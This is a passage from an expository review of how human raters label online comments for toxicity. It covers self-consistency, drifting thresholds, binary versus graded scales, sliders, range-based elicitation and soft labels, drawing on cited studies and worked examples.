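| Misclicks and lapses | Any comment, including obvious ones | Both ways |
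| Haste | Comments that need careful reading | Towards the answer a quick reading suggests, in the hastier session |
| Drifting threshold | Comments near the threshold, on any subject | Mostly one way |
| Changed belief | Comments on one subject or with one expression | One way, and the change lasts |
| Different criterion | Comments that are toxic by one standard and not by another | Opposite ways for different kinds of comment |
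| Preceding comments | Comments that follow different ones the second time | Depends on what came before |
| Imagined context | Replies that make little sense alone | Both ways, and less often if raters see the thread |

**Drifting thresholds.** A rater who becomes stricter between sessions will mostly change labels from "not toxic" to "toxic", whereas momentary noise causes as many changes in one direction as the other. If the rater's threshold falls by one standard deviation of that noise, a comment halfway between the old and new thresholds goes from a 31% chance of being labelled "toxic" to a 69% chance. Its label has a 57% chance of changing between the two sessions, and a change to "toxic" is five times as likely as the reverse.

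A large enough shift could also explain the rater in the bilingual hate-speech study who repeated only 20% of their labels. Independent noise around a fixed threshold would leave average self-agreement at 50% or higher.

Mood can temporarily move the threshold. Thurstone observed that a person in a generous and tolerant mood may see more merit than usual in two handwriting specimens at once. Similarly, a toxicity rater having a bad morning might find many mild comments slightly worse than usual. With only one comment, we can't tell whether the impression or the threshold moved, because $p$ depends only on the distance between them. If ratings of many unrelated comments shift in the same direction in the same session, the threshold is more likely to have moved.

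A rater may also learn something that changes how they read particular comments. Zhang and colleagues give the example of new or uncommon words. A rater who doesn't know that a harmless-looking word is a coded insult will label the comment "not toxic", and may label it "toxic" after finding out. The rater should then also relabel other comments that use the word, leave the labels on unrelated comments alone, and keep the new label on later viewings. Averaging the two labels makes little sense here, because the rater knew more when giving the second one.

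**Different criteria.** Verheyen and colleagues question the assumption that people apply the same criteria each time and vary only in how strictly they apply them. Someone might count chess as a sport one day because it is a competitive game, and hiking another day because it is physical exercise. The researchers used a statistical model to group students by their criteria, based on which items they accepted. Between the first and second sessions, 73% of the students changed groups for at least one of the six categories. The researchers say this probably overestimates how often people switch, because they chose categories for which people were already known to use different criteria.

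Toxicity labelling seems open to the same problem, since Jigsaw's instructions allow raters to call a comment "toxic" either because it is rude or because it might drive someone away. A rater thinking mainly about rudeness may label a coarse joke between friends toxic and a politely worded insult not toxic. If they later think more about whether the comments might drive someone away, they may reverse both labels. A drifting threshold can't explain that, because it would move both comments in the same direction.

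**Preceding comments.** A mildly rude comment may seem harmless after a vicious one and harsh after a friendly one, which psychologists call contrast. Raters can also repeat the label they have just given. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) checked whether successive labels were correlated in three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of both effects. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) also found that raters' judgments depend on the order of the items. Thurstone expected contrast to be weak for complex items such as handwriting, so contrast may be only one of several reasons why order matters.

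The order of the comments therefore affects what a relabelling study measures. If raters see the comments in the same order both times, each comment is influenced by the same neighbours, and the raters look more consistent than they would in ordinary work. If the order is randomised again, the effect of different neighbours becomes part of the measured noise. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that the layout of the form also affected how raters labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One version put all the options on one screen, while others asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens. A relabelling study should therefore keep the layout the same in both rounds.

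Raters usually see a comment without the conversation around it, and may imagine a different conversation each time. For example, "You would know" could be a compliment or a sneer. Zhang and colleagues note that a rater may be more forgiving if they assume the comment is a reply to something toxic. They also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which judgments of most comments changed when people saw more of the context.

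Hampton and colleagues tested whether context makes people classify everyday things more consistently, as it should if missing context is the main cause of inconsistency. Some students had no context, while others read a scenario that explained why the classification mattered, such as tax rules for furniture or the layout of a department store's stock database. Consistency was between 89% and 91% in every condition. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point difference but could easily have missed a smaller one.

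One scenario did seem to help. Students who classified tools for the department store were consistent 90% of the time, compared with 87% for students given no scenario. Hampton and colleagues suggest that this scenario helped because people could picture a familiar place, while most of the others only gave a purpose. An actual conversation is more specific than either kind of scenario, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether showing raters the thread would help.

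### What toxicity labels can confirm

The relabelling studies support the prediction that label changes are concentrated on borderline comments. The French rater's changes are the most direct evidence. In the bilingual study, changed labels were linked to texts that divided the group. This evidence is less direct because raters have different thresholds, but it fits the model if many of those thresholds are similar, since a text near one rater's threshold would then be near other raters' too.

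An overall self-agreement score is not enough to test the other predictions. To check for drift, researchers would have to report how many labels changed in each direction. If 60 labels changed, for example, a split of 30 and 30 would fit momentary noise, while 50 and 10 would suggest that the raters' standards had changed. To test the curve, researchers would need a separate measure of how toxic each rater finds each comment, such as a graded rating from another session. They could then check whether the chance of a changed label falls from about half at the threshold to nearly zero far from it.

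A third rating would help separate causes that look the same after two. Suppose a rater answers "not toxic" the first time and "toxic" the second. If they have changed their mind, the third answer should usually be "toxic". If the second answer was a misclick on an obviously harmless comment, the third should almost always be "not toxic". If the comment is at the rater's threshold, the third answer could just as easily be "toxic" as "not toxic".

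## What do binary labels and Likert scales fail to record?

A toxicity label can stand for three different quantities: how toxic the comment is (severity), the chance that a reader would call it toxic at all (probability), and how sure a particular rater is of their answer (confidence). All three are high for a death threat, so it makes little difference which one the label records. But the three can differ for mild comments, and a yes-or-no question or a short scale doesn't record them separately.

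### Severity, probability and confidence

Most readers would probably call the reply "That's a pretty dumb argument" rude without hesitating, so probability and confidence are high although severity is low. A coded insult that only one reader in five recognises may seem vicious to those readers, but a random reader has only about a 20% chance of calling it toxic. If we rank the two comments by their share of "toxic" answers, the mild one ranks far higher.

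The standard scores in this field are shares of that kind. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, note that each comment's score in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data is the proportion of raters who answered "toxic" or "very toxic". A comment that all ten raters find a little rude and label "toxic" therefore scores 1.0, while one that six raters find very toxic and four find harmless scores 0.6.

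Perspective's scores can also be misread as severity. Kumar and colleagues describe a score as the likelihood that an audience would perceive a text as toxic. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found the comment not at all toxic. Read as severity, 0.83 would mean serious abuse, but it is a wrong prediction of how readers would react. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores shouldn't be read as probabilities either, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real discussion. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object.

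Zhang and colleagues also point out that labels let developers estimate the probability that a rater with limited time and attention calls a comment toxic, but developers want the probability that an average reader would.

Some newer tools separate these quantities. Google Cloud's *ClassificationCategory*, a reference page for its text moderation service, lists "confidence" and "severity" as two numbers for each category of harmful text. Confidence is the classifier's certainty that the category applies. Only the second version of the model returns a severity.

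Human raters, too, can partly separate the strength of an emotion from their confidence that it is there. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, asked three master's students whether each of 700 English sentences was emotional or neutral, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 3. Students who answered "emotional" also rated the emotion's strength from 1 to 3. On the 304 sentences that all three called emotional, strength and confidence were correlated (between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the student). Nobody rated an emotion as very strong while being unsure that it was there, but the students were sometimes fully confident about weak emotions, such as in a small-talk remark that another person has an interesting life.

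This is modest evidence about toxicity, because it comes from three raters and concerns a different subject. Still, a rater can be certain that a comment is slightly toxic. The form used for the French forum data can't record that judgment either. Its two "maybe" answers express doubt, so a rater who is sure that a comment is slightly toxic should answer with a firm "yes".

### What "unsure" can mean

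Raters can choose "I'm not sure" for unrelated reasons, but the recorded answer is the same. One rater fully understands the both-parties comment, finds it a bit toxic and picks the option nearest the middle. Another can't tell whether "You would know" is a compliment or a sneer without the previous comment. A third has all the context they need for a comment that repeats a slur in order to condemn it, but still can't decide whether repeating the slur counts as toxic. A finer scale would help the first rater, the rest of the thread would help the second, and a clearer rule would help the third.

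Jigsaw's instructions tie the "hard to say" option to doubt about context. But one of the prompts for language models in *"You" Is Not Toxic* omits that explanation and places the option between "not toxic" and "toxic", where it looks like a midpoint.

Researchers often treat "I'm not sure" as a midpoint between "toxic" and "not toxic". In part of their analysis, Goyal and colleagues average the codes (−1 for "toxic", 0 for "I'm not sure", 1 for "not toxic") and count a comment as toxic if the average is below zero. Suppose one rater answers "toxic" and four answer "I'm not sure". The average is −0.2, so the comment counts as toxic. If two answer "toxic" and three answer "not toxic", the average is +0.2 and the comment doesn't count as toxic, even though twice as many people called it toxic. The first result makes sense only if the four unsure raters meant that the comment was halfway between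 toxic and not toxic.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses about 128,600 labels of offensive language and recodes "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2. Two answers of "maybe" then have the same average as one "yes" and one "no". The variance, which the paper also uses, distinguishes these two cases, but it can't show whether "maybe" meant mild offence or missing context.

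Instructions can also push doubtful answers in one direction. Goyal and colleagues tell raters to lean towards "yes" or "I'm not sure" when in doubt about whether a comment is insulting. If researchers later count "unsure" as 0, as they usually do for toxicity, they turn some answers given out of caution into "not insulting".

### One comment on two scales

To see how a coarse scale records a comment that a rater finds slightly toxic, suppose the rater typically perceives its toxicity as 0.30 on a line from 0 to 1. As in the threshold model, this perception varies from one viewing to the next, here with a standard deviation of 0.1.

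If the question is yes-or-no and the threshold is 0.5, the comment is two standard deviations below the threshold. The rater answers "not toxic" about 98% of the time and gives the same answer on two viewings about 96% of the time. The label is very stable, but it doesn't record that the rater found the comment slightly toxic.

If the same rater uses a scale of five equal steps, with boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they choose the second step about 68% of the time, and the first and third about 16% each. The chance that they give the same answer twice is the sum of the squares, 0.68² + 0.16² + 0.16², or about 52%. The five-step scale looks much worse when judged by self-agreement alone.

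But if we score each step by its midpoint (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on), the average of many answers is 0.30, exactly where the rater perceives the comment. The same calculation for other comments gives:

| Typical perceived toxicity | Chance of "toxic" on the yes-or-no question | Same yes-or-no answer twice | Same five-step answer twice | Long-run average on five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 73% | 0.13 |
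| 0.30 | 2% | 96% | 52% | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 73% | 46% | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 98% | 96% | 52% | 0.70 |

Averaging a rater's repeated scores can distinguish comments within the same step because the rater's judgment varies. Without that noise, comments at 0.25 and 0.35 would both get the second step every time, so we couldn't tell them apart. With noise, the first comment sometimes falls into the lowest step and the second sometimes rises into the third, so their averages differ.

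In principle, yes-or-no answers also reflect differences between comments. The chance of a "toxic" label is 0.6% for a comment at 0.25 and 6.7% for one at 0.35. But if each comment is labeled ten times, the most likely result for either is ten "not toxic" labels. The average of ten answers on the five-step scale would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is usually small enough to tell the two comments apart.

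Researchers rarely collect ten fresh answers from one rater. They normally average over different people, whose thresholds differ, so the result is closer to a typical reader's impression than to any individual's. A single answer on a five-point scale is also a rough measurement, with an error slightly larger than the rater's own noise.

Even so, the example shows that high self-agreement can come from recording less. A form with only one possible answer would have perfect self-agreement. Comparing raw self-agreement percentages therefore doesn't show which of two scales is better. A measure that accounts for the size of each change is fairer, because about nine in ten changes on the five-step scale are by a single step.

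Troiano and colleagues' data show the same effect between raters. They kept the label "emotional" only where a student had given the emotion the top strength, and changed all other labels to "neutral". This raised the number of sentences on which all three students agreed from 392 to 626 out of 700. But the number that all three called emotional fell from 304 to 7, so nearly all the agreement was now on "neutral". The gain disappears when agreement is corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.34 on the original labels, and the published counts give about 0.30 for the stricter ones.

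### Scales with a step for slight toxicity

Zhang and colleagues' complaint doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' five-step scale, which includes "slightly toxic", and raters often used its milder steps. The median of the five ratings was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, "slightly" or "moderately" toxic for 39%, and "very" or "extremely" toxic for 8%.

The 39% is a share of comments, not of individual answers. It isn't an estimate for the internet because Kumar and colleagues deliberately chose disputed comments. A fifth of their sample had Perspective scores between 0.7 and 0.8, while only a twentieth had scores below 0.1.

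Participants who chose "slightly toxic" seem to have found something wrong with the comment, rather than using the rating as a polite way to say "don't know". Anyone who chose that rating or a higher one also had to describe the problem. Of the comments rated "slightly toxic", 76% were labeled "insult" and 57% "identity attack". Kumar and colleagues give "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals" as an example from the mild-to-moderate range. A rater who found that remark only slightly toxic might well answer "no" on a yes-or-no form.

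*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses a seven-step scale with even more room at the lower end. "Slightly toxic" means a mildly negative or dismissive tone, and "somewhat toxic" means noticeable negativity or mild stereotyping. The both-parties comment easily fits within this range.

The sixth step of that scale is for explicit discrimination or a severe verbal attack, and the seventh is for text that many people would probably consider offensive or that amounts to hate speech. Near the top, the scale therefore shifts from how severe the text is to how likely people are to take offence. A crude joke that annoys nearly everyone could match the seventh description without matching the sixth.

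### What more steps don't fix

Adding a mild step to a scale doesn't guarantee that raters will use it the same way. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) reports agreement between raters who judged how strongly the reviewers of a scientific paper contradicted one another, on a scale from 0 to 3. Kappa was 0.81 for no contradiction and 0.72 for a strong one, but only 0.47 for a mild one. Some of that drop is expected, because raters can confuse a middle step with the one on either side, but the other middle step reached 0.63. The mild cases often involved hedged remarks such as "might be incremental", which are hard to rate. Slight toxicity may well be hard to rate for the same reason, though the exact figures for peer review can't be assumed to hold for online abuse.

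**Unequal steps.** A Likert scale orders its answers but doesn't fix the distances between them, so Jo and colleagues treat it as only ordered. Suppose raters place "not at all", "slightly" and "moderately" toxic at 0, 0.1 and 0.4 on the line, while researchers code them as 0, 1 and 2. A comment with two answers of "slightly" and a comment with one "not at all" and one "moderately" both average 1. But by the raters' own values, the second is twice as toxic, averaging 0.2 rather than 0.1. In the worked example, the average equals 0.30 only because the steps are equal and we know where they lie. If we didn't know the boundaries, the average would still rise with severity, but we couldn't use it to measure how severe a comment is.

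Likert scales don't record where each rater draws the line between labels. Two raters may perceive the comment at 0.30 with the same noise, but one starts using "slightly toxic" at 0.1 and the other at 0.35. The first will answer "not at all toxic" about 2% of the time and the second about 69% of the time. They disagree about what "slightly" means, but their ratings look like a disagreement about the comment.

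*Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) describes such habits among people rating replies to hateful and misleading posts. The researchers excluded four surveys because the respondents had used only one or two of the available scores. Agreement among the rest was still low, and the researchers suspected that some people treated "good" and "very good" as the same answer. When they merged the five answers into two, agreement rose on every dimension except the correction of factual errors. Both kappa and the rank correlation rose, so chance matches alone can't explain the improvement. Some of the finer distinctions probably came from raters' habits and contained little shared information about the replies.

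The numbers printed on a scale can change its meaning too. Jo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwarz and others in which the verbal endpoints stayed the same but the numbers ran either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to +5. People chose the lower half less often when it was negative, apparently because a negative number suggested the opposite of the quality instead of its absence. Toxicity has no obvious opposite, so negative numbers would be a poor choice. (Jigsaw's raters see only the words, and the codes from −2 to 1 come later.)

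The research that Jo and colleagues review doesn't settle how many steps a rating scale should have. Some studies found that extra steps made answers more consistent, while others found that very fine scales made them less consistent.

### From many answers back to two

Researchers can still discard the degrees on any scale after collecting the ratings. Kumar and colleagues keep their pilot survey's cutoff of "moderately toxic" when they model who finds comments toxic and when they test Perspective, so "slightly toxic" again counts as benign.

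The position of this cut can decide the label. In the worked example, the same rater labels the same comment, at 0.30, toxic on 84% of viewings if the toxic range starts at the second step, 16% if it starts at the third, and 0.1% if it starts at the fourth.

Combining several raters' answers removes more information. Among the comments whose median rating was "not at all toxic", only 28% had five identical ratings. In the other 72%, at least one of the five raters saw some toxicity, which the median does not record. A majority vote has the same effect. If five raters each have a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, a majority will call it toxic only 16% of the time. Over 100 such comments, we would expect 150 of the 500 individual answers to be "toxic", but only about 16 of the 100 final labels.

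Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers who use Perspective's score commonly turn it back into a yes-or-no label, using a cutoff that they choose study by study and often don't report.

### The form moves the threshold

A yes-or-no threshold also depends on how the form asks the question. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern and colleagues had 917 crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They gave every worker the same definitions but randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. One layout showed both categories on a single screen, where workers could tick either, both or neither. Two layouts showed the categories on separate screens, in opposite orders. In the other two, workers labeled all their tweets for one category and then went through them again for the other.

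The share of "hate speech" labels ranged from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5% among workers who judged all their tweets for hate speech first. The share of "offensive language" labels ranged from 51.6%, again on the single screen, to 59.0%. If perceived hatefulness is normally distributed, moving everyone's threshold by about a fifth of a standard deviation would produce the difference in hate speech labels. A shift of that size would not change the labels of most tweets, but it is enough to change the label of a tweet already close to the threshold.

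The single screen may have produced fewer labels because workers ticked one box and moved on, although they were free to tick both. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them think harder about the difference between hateful and merely offensive. Kern and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

The layouts also affected classifiers. Models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at predicting offensive language across the combined test data, although the gap was small (77% against 79–80%, the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive tweets).

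Kern and colleagues' experiment shows that the boundary between "yes" and "no" can fall in different places in two datasets with identical definitions, and the labels alone don't record where it fell. The experiment can't show whether a finer scale would make raters more consistent, because Kern and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps.

### The case for coarse labels

The most obvious advantage of coarse labels is speed. A rater with 40 seconds for each comment can answer a yes-or-no question without working out whether a remark is "somewhat" or "moderately" toxic. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single-screen form is the most common in practice because it takes fewer clicks. The time saved can go toward more raters or more comments, and the share of raters who answer "toxic" is a kind of graded score.

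Rules are also easier to write when there are only two answers. A team can explain, check and argue about a question like "Does this comment threaten someone?" A seven-point scale needs six boundaries, and raters can waver or disagree at each one.

Perhaps the best argument for binary labels is that moderators usually have to either leave a comment up or remove it. For example, Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which Hartmann and colleagues mention as part of the background to Perspective's rise, required platforms to remove clearly illegal content.

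Severity may not be the right guide to that decision. Kumar and colleagues asked participants separately whether they personally wanted to see each comment and whether it should be allowed online. Participants would have hidden from themselves only 37% of the comments they rated "slightly toxic" or higher. Thirty per cent of participants would have allowed every comment they saw to stay online, and about a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A developer who needs to predict what people want removed should ask them that directly, because toxicity ratings, however precise, measure something else.

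People want the cut-off for toxicity in different places. When Kumar and colleagues used a single cut-off on Perspective's score to predict what participants wanted to see, accuracy was 37%. With a separate cut-off for each participant, it averaged 68%. Adjusting the cut-off like this requires a graded score. A forum that decides to become stricter can also move its cut-off if its labels are graded, but if they are yes-or-no, it has to pay people to read the comments again. Coarse labels therefore suit a fixed rule for a single purpose much better than they suit datasets like Civil Comments, which researchers reuse for years.

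A form could ask for both, with a yes-or-no decision followed by a question about degree. But if only raters who answer "toxic" see the second question, as in the emotion study, the form won't record most slight toxicity. The rater who perceives a comment at 0.30 answers "not toxic" 98% of the time, and so would almost never see the second question.

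## Do sliders and ranges capture slight toxicity better?

A rater who finds a comment slightly toxic can mark it near the lower end of a slider instead of having to choose between "toxic" and "not toxic". But the slider doesn't make the rater consistent. When people in one experiment rated the same comment again within minutes, their marks moved by about a tenth of the scale. Other schemes also let raters express doubt by giving a lower and an upper bound, stating their confidence, or dividing points among several answers.

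### A position instead of a step

The rater in the earlier example perceives a comment's toxicity as 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between viewings. On a slider from 0 to 100, their marks would centre on 30. Two marks would differ by 11 points on average, and only about 3% of repeats would land on the same whole number. Exact matches are too rare to be a useful measure of consistency on sliders, so researchers report the average shift or the correlation between the two sets of scores.

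The slider removes only the rounding error of a scale with five equal steps. A single five-step answer differs from this rater's typical impression with a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.10 for a single slider mark. If the rater's answers were even 15% noisier when moving a handle than when choosing a step, the slider would be less accurate.

*Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) treats a slider as a Likert scale with about a hundred steps and simulates how the extra steps affect reliability. Each simulated person has a true score. Random error turns it into an impression, which falls into one of the available steps. If the error is the same for any number of steps, reliability rises as steps are added and then levels off. If the error grows with the number of steps, reliability peaks at a certain number of steps,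 and replacing a Likert scale with a slider makes the scores much less reliable.

Sun and colleagues consider it more realistic for error to grow with the number of steps on the scale, because people probably can't tell a 61 from a 62. But all three versions they simulate use a steep increase, tenfold between 2 and 20 steps, and a simulation can't show whether real raters behave this way.

Studies of real people have mixed results. Sun and colleagues cite one study in which a slider version of a personality questionnaire did worse than a six-answer version on several measures of validity. They also cite a 1939 study whose results favoured 18 to 24 steps. In the research that Jo and colleagues review, neither sliders nor stepped scales are consistently more reliable, but people rate the same things differently on each. A project that switches from steps to a slider therefore can't simply combine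 its old and new scores.

A slider also records only one number. A rater who is sure that a comment is moderately toxic puts the handle in the middle, but so might a rater who can't tell whether it is a harmless joke or a vicious insult.

### Example comments as anchors

In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) add example comments along the slider's scale, so the rater can compare a new comment with earlier ones, and a second handle, so the rater can mark a range instead of a point. They tested these ideas on judging the toxicity of short Wikipedia comments, how filling a pictured meal would be, and how old the person in a photo is. They recruited 655 crowd workers for the ratings and another 44 to compare items in pairs.

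The scale shows five to seven widely spaced examples at a time. As the rater moves the handle, the nearest examples on either side also appear. A new project has no rated examples to show, so someone first draws comments at random, replaces some until the set is varied, and arranges them along the scale. For the toxicity task, Chen and colleagues hand-picked seven comments that crowd workers had already rated in a pilot.

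Their first study tested the examples without the ranges. Some workers saw a slider labeled "not toxic at all" at 1, "somewhat toxic" at 4 and "extremely toxic" at 7. The points in between had only numbers, so no label described slight toxicity. Other workers saw the seven example comments instead of labels. Ten people rated each comment on each version, and the toxicity results cover about 80 comments.

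Disagreement about toxicity fell by 13% with the examples. The average standard error of the ten ratings dropped from 0.073 to 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the standard deviation between raters fell from about 0.23 to 0.20. Disagreement about food fell by a similar proportion, but disagreement about age rose from 0.028 to 0.044.

Chen and colleagues suggest that examples help when people don't already share a scale. Everyone knows what 40 years means, so replacing the number with a photo of a 40-year-old only adds doubt about the person in the photo. Toxicity has no such unit, so the full version of the tool shows both verbal labels and examples.

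The improvement on toxicity was modest. The examples' positions on the scale were based on the pilot workers' average ratings, so raters who use them partly adopt those workers' view of what a 0.3 looks like. That is useful for setting one common standard, but less useful for learning where each rater's own standard lies.

### How far does a mark move?

For their second study, Chen and colleagues had each worker rate a sequence of 20 items in which the first item appeared again in tenth and twentieth place. The control group saw only three fixed examples on the scale. The other group also saw their own earlier ratings as extra examples, except for their rating of the repeated item. The table shows the average change from the previous rating of that item, as a share of the scale:

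| Task | Group | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Control | 0.105 | 0.062 |
| Toxicity | Own ratings shown | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| Food | Control | 0.140 | 0.086 |
| Food | Own ratings shown | 0.126 | 0.052 |
| Age | Control | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| Age | Own ratings shown | 0.063 | 0.066 |

If the noise is normally distributed, an average shift of 0.105 implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 per viewing, close to the 0.1 in the worked example. Toxicity ratings were about as stable as guesses of age from a photo. The shifts also resemble those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated the similarity of texts twice on a five-point scale and their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, or 5–8% of the scale's length.

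Raters varied widely around this average. The 30% of control raters who moved most on the first repeat of a toxic or harmless comment shifted by 0.244 on average, which is more than a whole step on a five-step scale. The other 70% must therefore have shifted by only about 0.045.

Toxicity raters became significantly more consistent between the first repeat and the second. They may have settled on a standard, but they may also have remembered their last answer, since only nine other comments separated the repeats. The study also repeated only five comments, one for each sequence, so the exact figures could depend on the choice of comments.

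Showing people their own earlier ratings had no significant effect on any task. Chen and colleagues see a hopeful pattern among the toxicity raters whose ratings shifted most on the first repeat. By the second repeat, the median reduction in shift was 81% for those shown their earlier ratings and 69% for the control group. But the first group started with larger shifts (0.347 against 0.244), so they had more room to improve, and their ratings still shifted slightly more than the control group's on the second repeat (0.095 against 0.077).

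With example anchors, the standard deviation between raters was about 0.20. A within-rater standard deviation of 0.09 would account for roughly a fifth of that variance, far less than the 71–81% estimated from the two relabelling experiments by Abercrombie and others. But those experiments left at least two weeks between rounds and gave raters less chance to remember their earlier answers, so the slider itself may explain little of the difference.

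*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* used a much longer gap of four months between scoring rounds. In the first round, three raters placed 1,000 texts on a slider from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). The researchers then selected 220 texts on which one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 less disputed texts for comparison. Two of the raters scored these 250 texts again, and their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. In interviews, both recognised some of the texts but did not remember how they had scored them.

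These correlations probably understate how consistent the raters usually were. A text could enter the sample of disputed texts because a rater gave it an unusual score in the first round, and the rater is unlikely to repeat that score. This selection effect also helps explain why agreement between the two raters on the same texts rose from a correlation below 0.25 in the first round to 0.68 in the second. On the 30 less disputed texts, most scores changed by no more than 25 points, though a 25-point change is a whole step on a five-step scale.

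The third rater scored 391 of the 1,000 texts at exactly 0 and 234 at exactly 100. For nearly two-thirds of the texts, this person used the slider as if answering a yes-or-no question. Someone who rated toxicity the same way would record almost no slight toxicity, even though the slider allows scores in between.

### A range instead of a point

In the full Goldilocks tool, the rater sets two bounds. They first move the left handle up from the bottom of the scale, past every example that is clearly less toxic than the new comment, and stop at the first one that seems equally toxic or worse. They then move the right handle down from the top, past every example that is clearly more toxic, and stop at the first that seems equal or milder. The range between the handles is the part of the scale where the rater can't confidently separate the new comment from its neighbours. This range then becomes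 another example on the scale.

Suppose the scale has a polite correction at 0.05, "That's a pretty dumb argument" at 0.35 and a crude personal insult at 0.70. A rater might find the both-parties comment clearly ruder than the correction and clearly milder than the insult, but not know whether it is ruder than the remark about the argument. The rater might then give it a range of 0.1 to 0.4.

Ranges can distinguish disagreement between raters from uncertainty within each rater, even when the average score is the same. If one rater marks a comment 0.1–0.2 and another marks it 0.5–0.6, each has a fairly definite view and they disagree. If both mark it 0.1–0.6, both are unsure. The midpoints average 0.35 in both cases.

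In their third study, Chen and colleagues checked the ranges against direct comparisons. Separate workers looked at every pair within groups of ten comments and answered that one was more toxic, less toxic or indistinguishable from the other. The researchers then tried to reproduce the distribution of those answers in three ways:

- **From ranges:** a rater whose two ranges overlap counts as finding the comments indistinguishable.
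- **From single scores:** a rater who gives one comment a higher score counts as finding it more toxic, however small the gap.
- **From disagreement:** two comments count as indistinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals around their average scores overlap.

Ranges came closest to the direct answers, with an average distance of 0.332 for toxicity, compared with 0.367 for single scores and 0.451 for confidence intervals. This measure, Wasserstein distance, reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The order was the same for food. But the gain over single scores was only about 9% for toxicity, and some of it may come from the example comments on the scale used for ranges, since people who gave single scores had only verbal labels.

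The confidence intervals did worst because they treat disagreement between people as uncertainty about the comment. They overlapped for 43.5% of the toxicity pairs that people told apart in direct comparisons, compared with 22.1% for ranges.

A range still doesn't measure how much a rater's judgment changes from day to day. The rater sets both bounds in one sitting, and a bad mood could raise both. The width of the range also depends on the examples available. If no example falls between 0.05 and 0.70, even a confident rater has little to help them narrow the range. In the third study, nobody gave a range for the same comment twice, so the results don't show whether wide ranges predict unstable ratings.

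### Does stated doubt identify unstable ratings?

The width of the ranges was almost unrelated to how much other raters disagreed about the same item. In both the toxicity and the food task, width accounted for less than 1% of the variation in disagreement. The Estonian raters reported their certainty as "not at all certain", "partially certain" or "entirely certain", and it too was only weakly correlated with their disagreement (−0.09).

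These results may mean that doubt and disagreement are separate, as with the joke about religion that divides confident raters, or that people report their doubt too unreliably for it to correlate with anything. The Estonian raters said long texts made them uncertain, but their answers showed no such pattern. People also differ in how they use certainty scales. A fourth rater, who joined later, marked 392 of the 1,000 texts "not at all certain", more than any of the others.

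Repeat ratings could help decide between these readings. If stated doubt is informative, raters should later change their scores most on the texts they were unsure about. The best evidence on toxicity still comes from Delaval and colleagues' study of one French rater, who changed labels almost only on comments that got a "maybe". Even a simple question about doubt may therefore identify borderline comments, although this rater expressed doubt when giving the new answer, not before.

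Letting raters answer "unsure" may work better than asking them for precise numbers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that people are only slightly overconfident on questions with two answers but much more overconfident when they state a numerical confidence interval, so its 480 raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label of an image.

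### Spreading weight over several answers

A rater can also divide their belief among the answers. A rater who is sure the comment is mildly toxic puts all the weight on "slightly toxic", while one who thinks it is either a joke or a serious insult might put half on "not at all toxic" and half on "very toxic". A slider can't show this difference, and a wide range can't show that the second rater has ruled out the middle.

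Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested the idea on small, blurry photos of objects such as frogs and trucks. Raters gave the most likely label and its probability, could add a second label and probability, and ticked any labels that were definitely wrong. If a rater gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the labels the rater had not excluded. The result is a soft label, a distribution over answers instead of a single category.

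Single labels can hide doubt that all raters share. If every rater is 51% sure of one answer and 49% sure of another, they all choose the first and appear unanimous. Collins and colleagues instead asked raters for probabilities. Classifiers trained on these answers from about six raters per image did about as well as ones trained on single labels from about 51. But each answer took much longer, so the method reduced rating time much less than it reduced the number of raters. The form also asked raters to consider how 100 other workers would respond, so the probabilities mix raters' own doubt with their predictions of what others would choose.

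More detailed answers did not help in a larger experiment about emotion. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) had 1,960 crowd workers use a five-step scale to judge how positive or negative the expressions were in 40 ambiguous photos of faces. Workers either chose one answer, ticked every plausible answer, ranked the plausible ones, or divided 100 tokens among the five. Half of each group gave their own view, and the other half predicted other people's answers. The researchers compared the results with the single answers of 50 separate workers.

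Workers took longer to divide tokens among the answers than to tick boxes, and were no more accurate. They picked suitable answers but put too much weight on a few of them, almost regardless of how ambiguous the face was. They did best when they ticked every answer they thought other people would choose. Six workers who did this outperformed ten who each chose a single answer, and needed 21.4% less time in total.

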